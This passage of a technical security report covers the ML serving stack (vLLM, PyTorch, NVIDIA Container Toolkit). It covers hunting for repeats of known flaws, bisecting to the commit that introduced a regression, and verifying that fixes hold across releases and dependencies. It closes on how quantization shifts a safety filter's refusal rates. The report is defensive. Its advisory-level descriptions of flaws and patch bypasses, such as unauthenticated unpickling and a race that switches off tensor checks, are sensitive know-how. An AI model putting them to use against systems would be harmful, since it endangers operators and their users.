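| Recall | 35% | 36% | 14% |
| Tokens used, in millions | 52 | 384 | 15 |

INFRASCOPE found about as many real flaws as Claude Code, with less than a seventh of the tokens and far fewer false alarms. Vulnhalla used the fewest tokens per real flaw, roughly 1.5 million against INFRASCOPE's 2.2 million, but someone would have had to dismiss 16 false alarms to get ten real flaws.

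The recall figures are less reliable than they look. The three tools' detections add up to 59 at most, so at least ten of the 69 flaws came from somewhere else, which Dong and colleagues do not explain. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody found. The successes depended heavily on the LLaMA-Factory flaw, which led to 12 of the real findings, in three other projects. The evaluation used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025. A current model might need less guidance, which could narrow INFRASCOPE's lead over a general coding agent.

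Most of the seven false alarms came from wrong assumptions about who is allowed to do what. INFRASCOPE flagged a notebook in IsaacSim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, because it runs code that the user types, which notebooks are meant to do. It also flagged files that came from the operator rather than an attacker, and some database functions whose inputs an outsider would not normally control. The chat service could avoid some of these mistakes by giving the verification agent its threat model.

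Most of the 45 misses occurred because INFRASCOPE did not inspect the vulnerable code. It stopped after three rounds of inspection per repository, and in GPT-SoVITS, a speech program with many similar web forms, it never opened some of the vulnerable files. When the researchers raised the limit, it found the missing candidates after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. It also missed loading code spread over several modules because its map of the repository did not mark all the modules as relevant.

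That map also caused problems in OpenClaw, an agent project where the researchers used one known flaw to look for others like it in the same code. INFRASCOPE found two, then began searching irrelevant modules because its list of roles did not suit the project. It found a third after a person corrected the map. A team using this method should therefore check the map before the search starts.

Developers have so far acknowledged 11 of INFRASCOPE's findings, and four have CVEs.

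### Fingerprints, queries and agents

Signature matching finds exact copies of known vulnerable code more cheaply than an agent, by turning that code into a fingerprint. VUDDY, one of the older tools, takes each function that the fix removed lines from, strips out the comments, replaces variable names with placeholders and computes a hash. It then hashes every function in the target the same way and reports any matches. It can find a copy whose variables have been renamed, but it misses one with even a single added line of code, because that changes the hash.

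*Recurring Vulnerability Detection* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested five such tools on 4,569 repeated flaws in C and C++ code. Of the 592 flaws repeated in a different project, about a quarter were exact copies and nearly two thirds had changes beyond renaming. Across the whole set, VUDDY found 85% of exact copies but only 28% of the heavily changed ones. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers built the collection from flaws that at least one of the five tools had detected, plus neighbouring versions of the same code.

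Their own tool, AntMan, follows data between functions and accepts approximate matches. It reached 85% recall and 84% precision on the same collection, though its designers had studied that collection first. *VulCoCo* (2025) instead passes uncertain matches to a language model. It found a copied flaw in radare2 that existing tools had missed after changes to names and formatting.

For the chat service, fingerprints suit the C++ and GPU code in PyTorch and vLLM, where developers often copy a kernel and adjust it. They also take little enough compute to run for every advisory.

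Query-based static analysis is the better choice when the team can state the mistake as a rule. Of the two common tools, Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of the source code, while CodeQL answers queries about what the code means, such as where a value can end up (*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, 2026). One simple pattern can find every use of `recv_pyobj`, but finding the uses that matter takes more work because the pattern does not show whether an outsider can connect to the socket.

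Writing such rules takes an expert's time. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, automated the work with BUGSTONE-E2E, a system that turned 2,710 past fixes into 1,033 rules. Each rule names the functions to look for and the conditions that make their use unsafe. Ordinary code finds the matching places and removes those that are clearly harmless, then a small language model judges the rest. On PyTorch, this reduced 38,605 places to 295 findings. The team tested 195 of them further, saw evidence of the flaw in a running program for 95, and rated 27 as confirmed exploitable. Many of the findings involve unsafe deserialisation, so PyTorch's maintainers might regard some as documented behaviour.

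Rule-based scanning misses types of flaws that its rules don't cover. Wu and colleagues also scanned an old version of Pillow, the image library that vLLM uses, which contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. Only five reached the language model. The system could not have found eight of the others because it had no rules for those types of weakness. Some flaws don't fit this kind of rule, including those that depend on a sequence of events. A vLLM bug that mixes up two tenants' cached data after a cancelled request would probably be one of them, and GRIEF's approach of replaying overlapping requests suits it better.

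Queries have the advantage of giving the same answer every time. In ten identical scans of Pillow, BUGSTONE-E2E's language model reported between 125 and 147 findings per scan, but only 56 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in all ten. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found the same problem in JavaScript code. Among findings reported by AI models but not by Snyk's static analyser, half appeared in only one of five repeated scans. Snyk sells that analyser and its results served as the reference, so the study provides little evidence about which findings were correct. It is still good evidence that a single empty result from an agent means less than an empty result from a well-tested query.

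An agent is worth using when the code reimplements the flawed code rather than copying it, or when the data passes through a command, a file or a message queue on its way to the sink. An agent also complements Cloudflare's trace stage, which looks for repositories that use the flawed code, because it can find variants that share no code with the original.

### From an advisory to a finished search

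The chat service could combine these methods in response to a real advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), which appeared on 16 July with a severity score of 9.1. A backup subsystem in SGLang unpickles messages from a ZeroMQ socket without authentication, which repeats the ShadowMQ mistake. The chat service runs vLLM rather than SGLang, so the inventory check takes a minute and finds nothing to patch. The search for the same flaw in other code then goes as follows.

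1. The team describes the cause without using SGLang's names: a process accepts messages on a port that other machines can reach, and unpickles them without checking who sent them. The attacker is the neighbour on the cluster network. The description should come from the code as it was before the fix. Wu and colleagues warn that a fix may add a check some distance from the dangerous operation, so a rule based on the added lines can end up detecting repairs.

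2. An engineer turns the description into a query and tries it on the vulnerable SGLang version and on vLLM's old V0 engine. If it misses either, it is too narrow.

3. The team lists the code to search, starting with modules that pass messages between processes. These include vLLM's communication code at the deployed version, any plugins, and the link between the gateway and the adapter checker. Their direct callers come next.

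4. Fingerprints and the query run over everything on the list. An agent then reads the first two tiers, with instructions to follow data through commands, files and queues. It has a spending limit, but the team extends the limit if first-tier files remain unread, since that was INFRASCOPE's main weakness.

5. Somebody compares each match with the threat model. vLLM may well unpickle messages between its own nodes, which its documentation allows for on an isolated network. The team therefore tests whether the port is reachable from outside that network. If it is, the firewall needs correcting. Unpickling a tenant's data in the gateway would be a vulnerability wherever the port was. Matches that survive this check go to triage as findings.

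6. The team saves the query and adds it to the tests that run on every code change, so that a developer who makes the same mistake next month hears about it before the code is merged. It also records the versions it searched, the files the agent read and the reasons for each rejection.

The search is finished when every match has a verdict and the first two tiers contain no unread files. If the money runs out first, the record should list the unread files so nobody later mistakes a partial search for a clean result.

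## Finding the change that introduced a flaw

Once the team has a reproducer (a saved input or request sequence that triggers a flaw), it can look for the commit that introduced the flaw. Knowing that commit helps the team work out which releases are affected, and whoever fixes the flaw can read a few dozen lines instead of a whole engine. Three studies of OSS-Fuzz suggest that such a commit usually exists but can be much older than the bug report.

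### How old the flaws are

*Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) examined about 23,000 bug reports and classed 77% of the bugs as regressions. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found a median of five days between a bug's introduction and its detection. But *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found a median of two days between detection and fix, and 324 days between introduction and fix. Medians don't add up exactly, but the gap of some 300 days between that last figure and the sum of the other two needs explaining.

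The studies measure from different starting points. ClusterFuzz replays each crash on earlier builds to find the range of commits in which it first appeared, and Ding and Le Goues start counting at the end of that range. Keller and colleagues work backwards from the fix through the version history to the commit that probably introduced the faulty lines, and start counting there.

Suppose a developer writes an image parser with a bug in it on 1 January. On 14 November the project adds a fuzz target for the parser, on 19 November the fuzzer finds a crash, and on 21 November the developer fixes it. The reproducer cannot crash a build that has no fuzz target, so ClusterFuzz dates the bug to 14 November, which makes the detection time five days. The version history shows that the bug was introduced on 1 January, 324 days before the fix. The five days measure how quickly the fuzzer found the bug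 once the fuzz target existed, and the 324 days measure how long users had the bug.

Cases like this are common. Of the bugs that Keller and colleagues could trace to a commit, 47% entered the code before the project started using OSS-Fuzz.

Zhu and Böhme count a bug as a regression if they could identify the commit that introduced it, even if that commit is a year old, so their 77% doesn't measure how recently the bugs were introduced. The share rises from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports, presumably because the early reports clear out the oldest bugs.

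The 324 days are an estimate, because the version history can point to the wrong commit if a fix works around a bug instead of correcting it. Still, 41% of the traced bugs had lasted more than a year, so the chat service should keep its old builds for longer than that.

### Bisection

Bisection locates a change by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a good version and a bad one. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, describe how ClusterFuzz does this automatically. The chat service could follow much the same procedure:

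1. Minimise the reproducer by removing every request and setting that the flaw doesn't need. A short reproducer runs faster, and it works on more old versions because it uses fewer features that they may lack.
2. Find a bad version, usually the current one, and a good one, by going back release by release until the flaw disappears.
3. Test the midpoint. If it is bad, the flaw entered at or before that commit. If it is good, the flaw entered later. Repeat on the half that remains.
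4. Record the result as the introduced range, which may be one commit or several.
5. After a repair, search in the same way for the point where the reproducer stops working, and record the fixed range.
6. List the releases whose history includes the introducing commit but not the fix.

In a hypothetical example, the newest version of vLLM crashes on a malformed image, but a version 1,024 commits older does not. At the project's pace in June 2026, 1,024 commits take 16 days. Commit 700 of those 1,024 introduced the flaw.

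| Build | Commit tested | Result | Commits still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Good | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Bad | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Good | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Bad | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Good | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Good | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Good | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Bad | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Good | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Good | 700 |

If a build and test take an hour, the search takes ten hours, while testing every commit would take six weeks. Doubling the number of commits adds only one build and test to the search.

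A search over daily builds stops before it reaches a single commit. In a bug report that Ding and Le Goues reproduce, the range in which the flaw was introduced covers two days. For vLLM, two days would be about 128 commits, and finding the one that introduced the flaw would take about seven more builds.

Release dates are not enough for the last step. A maintainer may create a release branch before commit 700 and publish the release a week later, in which case the release does not contain the flaw. The fixed range also needs some caution because it records only where one reproducer stopped working, and the fix may be incomplete.

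Bisection assumes that the software changed from good to bad once. If developers introduced a flaw, removed it by accident and then brought it back, the search finds only one of the two introductions. It can also lead to the change that introduced a different bug, because an old version may crash on the same input for another reason. *BugOss* (2024), a collection of real regressions for testing fuzzers, therefore has an oracle for each bug that takes into account other bugs in the same version. The chat service should likewise compare the type and location of each crash, not just check whether the server stopped.

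Google automated this search for fuzzer bugs in its own code. Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues report in *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* that developers fixed bugs in proprietary code 2.23 times faster when the bug report named a commit. Part of the difference may be because bugs that are easy to bisect are probably also easier to fix. The system adds the commit's author to the report but doesn't assign them the bug, because they may know nothing about the program that crashed.

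### Flaws that appear only sometimes

A single replay is enough only if the flaw appears every time. If it appears with probability p in each replay of a bad version, then k replays in a row all come out clean with probability

(1 − p)^k

and the team wrongly marks the version as good. For p = 0.3, 12 clean replays leave a 1.4% chance of this mistake and 13 leave 0.97%.

That is the risk for one version, and the search in the example tests ten. If the oracle raises no false alarms, the team can misjudge only bad versions, but in the worst case all ten are bad. With 13 replays each, the chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − (1 − 0.0097)^10, or about 9%. With 20 replays each, it is 0.8%. A flaw that appears in only 5% of replays would need about 135 replays per version for similar confidence. Bad versions usually need far fewer replays, because the team can stop at the first failure.

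The team can run 13 replays per version and, when the search ends, run 20 more on the version just before the accused commit. The extra replays can expose an earlier mistake because, if the team wrongly clears a bad version, every commit still under suspicion comes after the real culprit. The search then ends on an innocent commit, and the version just before it is a bad one that the team has marked as good. In the example, this method takes fewer replays than using 20 throughout, and the chance of accusing the wrong commit without noticing falls below one in 10,000.

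All of this depends on knowing p. If the flaw appears in six of 20 trial replays, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 12%, and a bad version would then pass all 20 replays about 8% of the time. The rate can also differ between versions, for instance because an older scheduler makes the timing that triggers the flaw rarer. Each replay should start from a fresh server, since a warm KV cache could make the flaw appear every time or never.

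Ding and Le Goues found that developers had left 86% of intermittent bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs. They identified 13% of bugs as intermittent. The real share is probably higher, because ClusterFuzz usually ignores crashes it can't reproduce unless they keep happening.

Slowdowns are also difficult to bisect. Suppose a test fails when a request takes more than 20 seconds. One commit raises the time from 5 seconds to 19, and a later one raises it to 20.5. Bisection identifies the second commit as the cause, although the first added 14 of the 15.5 extra seconds. Abreu and colleagues stopped reporting bisection results for timeouts and memory exhaustion after developers complained about cases like this. For delays like those GRIEF found in vLLM, the team should record the measured time at each version and look for the largest jump.

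### What breaks the search in machine-learning software

If about 9.4% of builds fail, as on OSS-Fuzz, and the failures are independent, a search of ten builds will hit at least one failure about 63% of the time. A version that doesn't build can't be marked good or bad, so the team should skip it and try a neighbouring one. If none of the last few candidate versions build, the team can only report a range of changes that may have introduced the flaw.

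Old versions of a program are harder to get working. In *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) tried to set up 25 OSS-Fuzz programs with known regressions and gave up on 15. Seven did not build, three failed when the researchers added a fuzzer's instrumentation, three did not show the reported bug at the reported commit, and two needed particular old versions of several libraries. A saved container image avoids most of these problems.

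Compiling an engine's GPU kernels can take far longer than running the reproducer. The team can first search the nightly images it has already built, which leaves only a day's commits to compile. Many of those commits change only Python code, so they can share compiled kernels.

An old vLLM version rejects the reproducer's request if it doesn't recognise one of the settings, and a carelessly written script then records that version as good. Before classifying a version, the script should send a harmless request that uses the same features and check that it gets a normal answer. If the request fails this check, the version is untestable.

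Renaming causes a similar error. Abreu and colleagues describe a function that looks up a value under a fixed name. When a developer changes the name, the old reproducer stops working and the system marks the bug as fixed. Later the fuzzer finds the same bug under the new name, and bisection wrongly identifies the renaming as the change that introduced it.

Changes to the fuzz target can also alter what a saved input means. In the FlashFuzz example, a first byte of 19 selects number type 7 because the target supports 12 types and 19 mod 12 is 7. If somebody adds a thirteenth type, the same byte selects type 6, and the saved file describes a different tensor. The team should save the tensor as well as the bytes and, if possible, use the same version of the fuzz target throughout a search.

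The flaw may have come from outside the repository, in a new version of PyTorch, a GPU kernel library or a driver. A search through vLLM's commits will then find nothing, or it will end at the commit that raised a dependency's version number. That commit is a correct answer but not a very useful one, because the new version may contain thousands of changes, so the search has to continue inside the dependency.

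### Searching several components at once

JAX, a numerical library used for machine learning, relies on XLA, a separate compiler, to produce its GPU code. The two projects change together, so an arbitrary pair of commits may not be compatible. JAX's *Investigating a regression* explains how its developers traced a 15% slowdown. They tested each nightly container between two releases, then rebuilt hourly versions with JAX and XLA kept in sync, and finally checked individual commits.

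NVIDIA has a tool that uses bisection to find the commit that caused a test failure. It first finds the latest container that passes the test and the earliest that fails. It then builds different commits inside one container until it has narrowed the cause to a single commit of JAX or XLA, along with a commit of the other project that reproduces the failure. This works because the company builds the containers every night, according to NVIDIA's *Build Pipeline Status*.

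The chat service could put every change to its test system on one timeline. Suppose it has taken in 1,000 vLLM commits, 20 dependency updates and four driver updates since the last good run. Bisecting these 1,024 changes still takes ten tests. Every point on the timeline is a combination of versions that the company has run, which avoids most incompatible pairs. Changing drivers is slow, so it is worth testing the current software on the old driver first. If the flaw remains, the driver updates alone can't be the cause.

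Some flaws depend on the versions of two components. vLLM's fix for unsafe weight loading could fail with older versions of PyTorch, so a search through vLLM's commits would give different answers depending on which PyTorch was installed. After finding a suspect change, the team should undo the changes to one component at a time in the failing system. If undoing either the vLLM change or the PyTorch change is enough to remove the flaw, the report should name both.

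Finding the change that introduced a flaw is possible only if each run records the exact revision of every component. With each build, OSS-Fuzz saves a `srcmap.json` file that lists the repository and commit of the project and its dependencies. For GPU libraries, NVIDIA's *staging containers* page has a command that prints the versions of CUDA, related libraries and selected Python packages inside an image. The chat service should also record the GPU model and the commit of the fuzz target, along with the driver version, build options and file hashes from its inventory.

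### Fuzzing the code that changed

If recent changes cause most new bugs, it makes sense to concentrate on them. Directed fuzzing does this by favouring inputs that come close to chosen lines of code, such as the lines in a new commit. Regression fuzzing covers the whole program but gives more weight to code that developers have changed recently or often. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *AFLChurn*, provide a regression fuzzer that reads these weights from the project's full commit history. In its basic form, a function's weight is

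1/t × log(f)

where t is the number of days since the last change and f the number of changes. If two functions have changed equally often, one last changed two days ago gets 50 times the weight of one last changed 100 days ago. The fuzzer then spends more time on inputs that run the heavily weighted code.

This works less well when nearly all changes are recent. In *SyzRisk*, Lee, Xu and colleagues studied the Linux kernel, which received an average of 219 commits a day in 2022. Changes less than a year old caused about 75% of the bugs newly found in 2021 and 2022, but within one year's commits, bug-causing changes had weights only 8% higher than typical harmless ones. vLLM receives less than a third as many commits, so it may have a milder form of the same problem.

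SyzRisk adds information about the kind of change a developer made. It uses 23 patterns of risky change drawn from 146 known bugs, each scored by how much more common it was in commits that caused bugs than in harmless ones. Changing a field in a data structure scored 2.34, and changing calls that manage memory scored 2.77. As a first approximation, the risks multiply, so a change that does both scores about 6.5.

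Lee and colleagues compared SyzRisk with Syzkaller, the standard kernel fuzzer, in three seven-day runs. On the 13 bugs that appeared in every run, SyzRisk was 61% faster on average, so it needed about 62% of the time. It was 24% faster than Syzkaller with a setting that gave older changes more weight, and a kernel version of AFLChurn was 16% faster. Results varied widely between bugs, and SyzRisk took twice as long as Syzkaller to find one of the deadlocks. More than half of all the bugs were missing from at least one run, so the 13 are the easier ones to measure.

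The chat service could write similar patterns for its engine. Given vLLM's past flaws, good candidates would be changes to integer types in GPU kernels, to the fields that identify a KV cache entry, and to the cleanup after a cancelled request.

The evidence for specialised fuzzers is weaker for the ten-minute test of a proposed change. Wolff and colleagues ran six fuzzers on ten real regressions, 20 times each. Between them, the fuzzers found five of the bugs within five minutes and six within an hour, but those designed for changed code had no clear advantage over general ones. One reason is preparation time, which counted towards the limit. SelectFuzz, a directed fuzzer, needed nearly 45 minutes to prepare one of the programs. *Effective Fuzzing within CI/CD Pipelines* reports cutting one part of this preparation from 34 minutes to 2.5 for a large program, though the full evaluation was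 still to come.

The saved corpus made a clearer difference. The fuzzers did significantly better when they started from inputs saved from two weeks of earlier fuzzing than when they started from the test files in the project's repository. Existing inputs triggered three of the ten bugs with no new fuzzing. The chat service should therefore begin each short test by replaying its corpus on the new code.

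A language model can also read a commit and write a test for it. *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (2025) presents Cleverest, which reproduced the bug for 11 of 24 bug-fixing commits. WAFLGo, a directed fuzzer, reproduced eight and took much longer. This task is easier than catching a bug when it is introduced, because a commit that fixes a bug gives strong hints about where the bug is. However, a fuzzer that started from Cleverest's tests found 13 more bugs in commits that had introduced them.

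For the nightly runs, Lee and colleagues suggest using SyzRisk alongside the ordinary fuzzer instead of replacing it. The chat service should split its fuzzing time the same way, because fuzzing that concentrates on this week's changes would be slow to find a flaw that has been in the code for two years. Kato and colleagues have built a system that tries to predict how much extra time to give a particular day's changes.

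## Checking that fixes hold across releases, branches and dependencies

Developers usually stop work on a repair once the reproducer no longer triggers the flaw in the new code. This is good evidence, but only for one input and one build. Attackers also read published fixes, and Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to bypass.

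A flaw that the team has marked as fixed can remain or return for five reasons:

- A later change undoes the fix.
- The fix covers one path to the flaw and misses another.
- The fix relies on a dependency, and the installed version of that dependency lacks what the fix needs.
- The fix is in the project's main code but never reaches a release that people use.
- The release contains the fix, but the company is still running an image from before it.

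### Fixes that miss another path

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a widely used GPU container runtime. In September 2024, NVIDIA released a fix for CVE-2024-0132, a container escape with a severity score of 9.0. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the weakness persisted after the patch. The toolkit checks a file path and uses it a moment later, and a malicious container can change what the path points to in between.

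*CVE-2025-23359*, a Huawei notice (Yupeng, 2025), explains why the first fix could be bypassed. The fix restricted paths that were symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, but a well-timed change could still get around the restriction. Huawei researcher Lei Wang also found the bypass. NVIDIA published this second flaw in February 2025, about five months after the first fix.

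The second fix also has conditions. Yupeng recommends version 1.17.4 as the fix, but Trend Micro lists it as vulnerable with the optional feature `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` turned on. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* notes that the flaw does not affect containers that get GPU access through the Container Device Interface. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), also covers a second product, NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters. The chat service's team therefore needs to know both the toolkit version and the host's configuration to tell whether a GPU host is safe.

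In vLLM, the missed path is usually another piece of code that does the same job. The page *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* in GitLab's vulnerability database lists 37 entries for 2026, and at least six describe an earlier fix or limit that left some path unprotected. For example, vLLM 0.24.0 fixed the slow text patterns from the first section in two of the three libraries that process patterns, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026). The third had no time limit until 0.26.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026). In another case, vLLM limited the length of decoded audio for transcription requests but not for chat requests, which used the same decoder.

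A search for variants of a flaw on the day it is fixed cannot find vulnerable code added later. One vLLM flaw put memory addresses into error messages, which helped attackers exploit a second flaw. The developers wrote a function to remove the addresses and applied it in four places. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) explains that code added "at or after the same time as the fix" did not use the function and leaked the same addresses.

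A permanent test can find the flaw if it covers every route that does the same job, not just the function the developers repaired. For the chat service, the test could check that no route accepting an image URL will fetch from an internal machine. The inventory already includes the running server's list of routes, so a script can send the reproducer to each route that accepts an image URL, once for each optional library the server might use. The test then covers a new route as soon as it appears in the list.

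### Fixes that rely on another project

GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) reports that vLLM loaded model weights with PyTorch's `torch.load` without the `weights_only` protection against malicious pickle files. vLLM's developers turned the protection on, but three months later PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that bypassed it.

The follow-up advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), states that vLLM's fix did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. It lists every vLLM version before 0.8.0 as affected and rates the severity at 9.8.

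Running the original reproducer on several PyTorch versions would not have caught this early, because the original malicious file did not use the new technique. Once PyTorch disclosed the technique, a team could add a second file that used it to the same test and run both files on every PyTorch version it had installed. Testing vLLM and PyTorch together is more reliable than reading version numbers. An operator who forces a repaired vLLM to run with an older PyTorch is still exposed, while a distributor may have patched an old version, as Debian did with PyTorch 1.7.1.

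### A flaw that vLLM fixed three times

It is hard to find clear public examples of a later change removing a security fix in machine-learning infrastructure. The closest is CVE-2025-62164, a vulnerability in vLLM. vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, which are numbers that a client sends in place of text. These may arrive as a sparse tensor, which stores only the nonzero values and their positions. An invalid position can make the server write outside the memory allocated for the tensor.

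According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off sparse tensor checks by default. If so, upgrading PyTorch removed a protection that vLLM had been relying on. NVD's later *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) states only that the checks are off by default. If they had always been off by default, vLLM never had this protection and the upgrade did not remove it.

The first fix, in November 2025, switched prompt embeddings off by default. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) called this fix insufficient in January, because the flaw remained for anyone who switched them on. NVD's record lists 0.13.0 as the first version to include the missing check.

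In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) recorded a way around that check. vLLM turned on a process-wide PyTorch setting, loaded the tensor, and then restored the old setting. If the server loaded two tensors from one request at the same time, the first to finish could switch the checks off while the second was still loading. A reproducer that sent one tensor at a time would have passed, so the team needs a version of such tests that loads tensors concurrently, similar to the traces that GRIEF generates.

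OSV lists this last problem as starting in 0.20.2rc0, a release candidate, and ending in 0.26.0. Taken literally, this range means that the fix worked from 0.13.0 to 0.20.1 and a later change broke it, but perhaps nobody tested the versions in between.

Evidence from other software suggests that developers do not reliably notice when they reintroduce a flaw. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) examined 78 security regressions at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and 72 bug reports in which a bug fix had introduced a security regression. The developers did not discuss security while fixing the bugs, and they assumed that tools would detect any new vulnerability. Tools that test a running program helped to find only about 30% of the regressions.

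### Fixes that never reach the running server

Many projects develop new work on a main branch and keep separate branches for releases. To repair an existing release, a maintainer has to copy the fix onto its branch, which is called backporting. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, the Orca Security researcher explained that he searches public Git histories for security fixes on the main branch that are missing from the latest release. Most of the commits refer to a GitHub security advisory by its identifier, which made the most severe cases easy to find, and an attacker could run the same search.

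Nisimi blames the manual work of backporting. Only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small teams tend to put features first. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it or the automation fails.

He put his results "in the thousands". The figure is rough, and such a search can produce false alarms, for instance when the flawed code was added to the main branch after the release split off. Running the reproducer for each result on the release would show whether the release has the flaw.

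The chat service can apply the method to vLLM by listing the security fixes made since the version it runs and checking whether that version has them. A commit copied to another branch gets a new identifier, so the service has to search by the changed lines or the advisory number.

Public version data is not accurate enough to replace this check. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) concerns the image and audio loader that bypassed vLLM's protections against request forgery. Its affected range runs from the start of the project to 0.26.0, but its list of individual affected versions omits 0.12.0, 0.20.0 and 0.24.0, probably because vLLM finished those releases on separate branches. A scanner that matched only the list would report all three as unaffected. The list also includes 0.1.0, one of vLLM's earliest releases, because the record doesn't identify the commit that introduced the flaw, which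 bisection could find.

Databases also differ on which release fixed a flaw. For an earlier request-forgery flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version, while NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-0597* lists 0.15.1 and describes another loading method that could bypass the fix until 0.17.0. For the leaked memory addresses, OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists a release candidate, 0.23.1rc0, while GitLab's page listed no solution.

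A correct release helps only if the company runs it. Public advisories don't cover images that a company failed to rebuild, because that failure is internal. For example, a team might upgrade vLLM in its chat service on Monday while one group of GPU machines keeps running Friday's image, or the build might reuse a cached layer that still contains an old copy of Pillow. In both cases the source code looks fixed. To catch this, a script should collect the digest of the image running on each machine and compare it with the digest of the image that passed the tests.

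The digest does not cover files that the engine downloads when it starts. A 2026 vLLM advisory describes how a server could load unreviewed code and weights even when the operator had pinned the model to a reviewed revision. The team should therefore also run its reproducers against a freshly started server that uses production settings.

### A permanent test and a record that reopens

Every fix should come with a reproducer that the team keeps running for as long as it runs the software, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the patch. The tests should cover each supported release with each set of dependencies, which could be a long list for the maintainers of vLLM. The chat service's team needs to test only the combinations it might use: the production version, the next one, and the one it would return to in an emergency. Running fifty 30-second reproducers on three combinations takes 75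 minutes on one server.

A test can also pass because it has stopped working. The team should keep one vulnerable image in an isolated sandbox and occasionally run the reproducer against it. If the reproducer no longer triggers the flaw, the test needs repair.

Each finding has a record keyed by an internal identifier that never changes. A CVE number is unsuitable because a bypass usually gets a new one. The prompt-embedding flaw already has three: CVE-2025-62164, CVE-2026-56340 and CVE-2026-73557. File names and line numbers change too often to serve as keys. The record can list all of these as aliases, so that when a bypass appears, the old record reopens and the engineer can see why the earlier fixes failed.

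In the following states, a test passes when the flaw does not appear.

| State | When the team uses it |
|---|---|
| Open | The test fails on a version that the company runs or might return to |
| Mitigated | The flaw is still there, but a setting or firewall rule blocks it, and a test checks that rule |
| Fixed in source | The test passes on the main branch |
| Fixed in releases | The test passes on every supported release and dependency set |
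| Deployed | The test passes on the exact images that all production machines are running |
| Reopened | A test fails again, somebody finds a bypass, or the protective setting changes |

Many trackers close a finding when a developer merges the fix, which is only the third row of this table. "Mitigated" should be a separate state because NVIDIA's second fix and vLLM's first fix for prompt embeddings both depend on leaving an option off. If someone later turns the option on, the tracker should reopen the record.

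A version table shows the current result for each combination. The results below are invented but follow the version ranges in the public records. All hosts use Container Toolkit 1.17.4 with the optional feature off.

| Test | Rollback, vLLM 0.20.0 | Production, vLLM 0.25.0 | Next, vLLM 0.33.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle files | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Slow text pattern, first two libraries | Fail | Pass | Pass |
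| Slow text pattern, third library | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Malformed prompt embeddings | Pass | Blocked by setting | Pass |
| Container escape through a changed path | Blocked by setting | Blocked by setting | Blocked by setting |

The team could stop using the third pattern library until it upgrades. The rollback column is more worrying, because restoring 0.20.0 after a bad upgrade would put a flaw the company had already repaired back into production. The team should choose a newer rollback version now.

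### Checks that measure a rate

A test for a memory error or a leak between tenants has a fixed answer, so one failure in 200 runs counts as a failure. Other checks have to allow for some mistakes. Suppose the chat service uses a safety filter, a small model that blocks requests for dangerous help. The filter will always make some mistakes, and although its judgement is learned, changes to the infrastructure can alter it. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, can have this effect. So can an edit to the chat template, which combines a conversation's messages and their labels into one text for the model. For example, a new template might label a user's message as an instruction from the operator.

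Research on quantised chat models shows why the filter needs its own test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the model's quality scores held steady or improved while its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that checked only quality could have approved all nine. The models were small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and none was a dedicated filter.

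Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that the share of harmful requests one Llama model complied with was 10.3 percentage points lower in a 4-bit version than in the original. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A different 4-bit format left the same model's behaviour unchanged, so the number of bits alone does not predict the effect.

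An overall rate can hide changes in individual answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes a test in which a Llama model's KV cache was reduced to three bits per value. The model's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but it complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused.

However, some changes of this kind are harmless noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.3% of benchmark answers switched between right and wrong when a run was repeated, and up to 2.8% when the hardware or serving software changed. Kaya therefore compares each 4-bit model with an 8-bit one as a control. The 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests but had no clear effect on the overall rate.

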